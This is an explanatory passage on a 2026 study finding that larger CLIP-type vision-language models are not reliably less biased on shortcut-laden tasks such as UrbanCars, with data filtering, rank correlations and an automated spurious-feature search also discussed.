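*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) tested 194 open CLIP-type models, the largest with 3.6 billion parameters, but no large chat models. The tasks were to classify hair colour in the celebrity portraits and car type in UrbanCars, a set of composite pictures that place a city or country car on a city or country background, next to an object such as a traffic light or a cow. In UrbanCars, the background and the object are both possible shortcuts, and the combinations of car, background and object type form eight groups. The table shows rank correlations across the models.

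| Property of the model | ImageNet accuracy | Portraits: worst group | UrbanCars: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of parameters | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
| ImageNet accuracy | – | 0.68 | 0.27 |

Larger models were better at ordinary recognition but not consistently better or worse on the worst UrbanCars group. Sarridis and colleagues made 26 comparisons in which only model size differed. The larger model had higher ImageNet accuracy in 25 of them. On UrbanCars, it did better in 12 and worse in 13, and scored 4.2 points lower on average. They also found that two models with almost the same ImageNet accuracy, 83.1% and 83.0%, scored 86.4% and 31.2% on the worst UrbanCars group.

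Sarridis and colleagues put more weight on the quality of the training data. Models trained on a carefully filtered set of about 2 billion images averaged 78.7% on the worst UrbanCars group, compared with 54.1% for a raw web crawl of similar size. They attribute the whole gap to filtering, but that claim is too strong because the two averages cover different networks. In a closer comparison from their own results, which used filtered and unfiltered data from the same source at a scale of a billion images, the models trained on filtered data scored 23 points higher on ImageNet and 28 points higher on the portraits, but both averages on UrbanCars were 62.0%.

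Both tasks require researchers to name the shortcut beforehand. *SPELUNKA* (2026) describes an automated search that needs no labelled groups. The search uses image captions and a language model to propose features that a vision-language model may wrongly associate with a concept. Like SpuriVerse, it can find associations that nobody thought to test.
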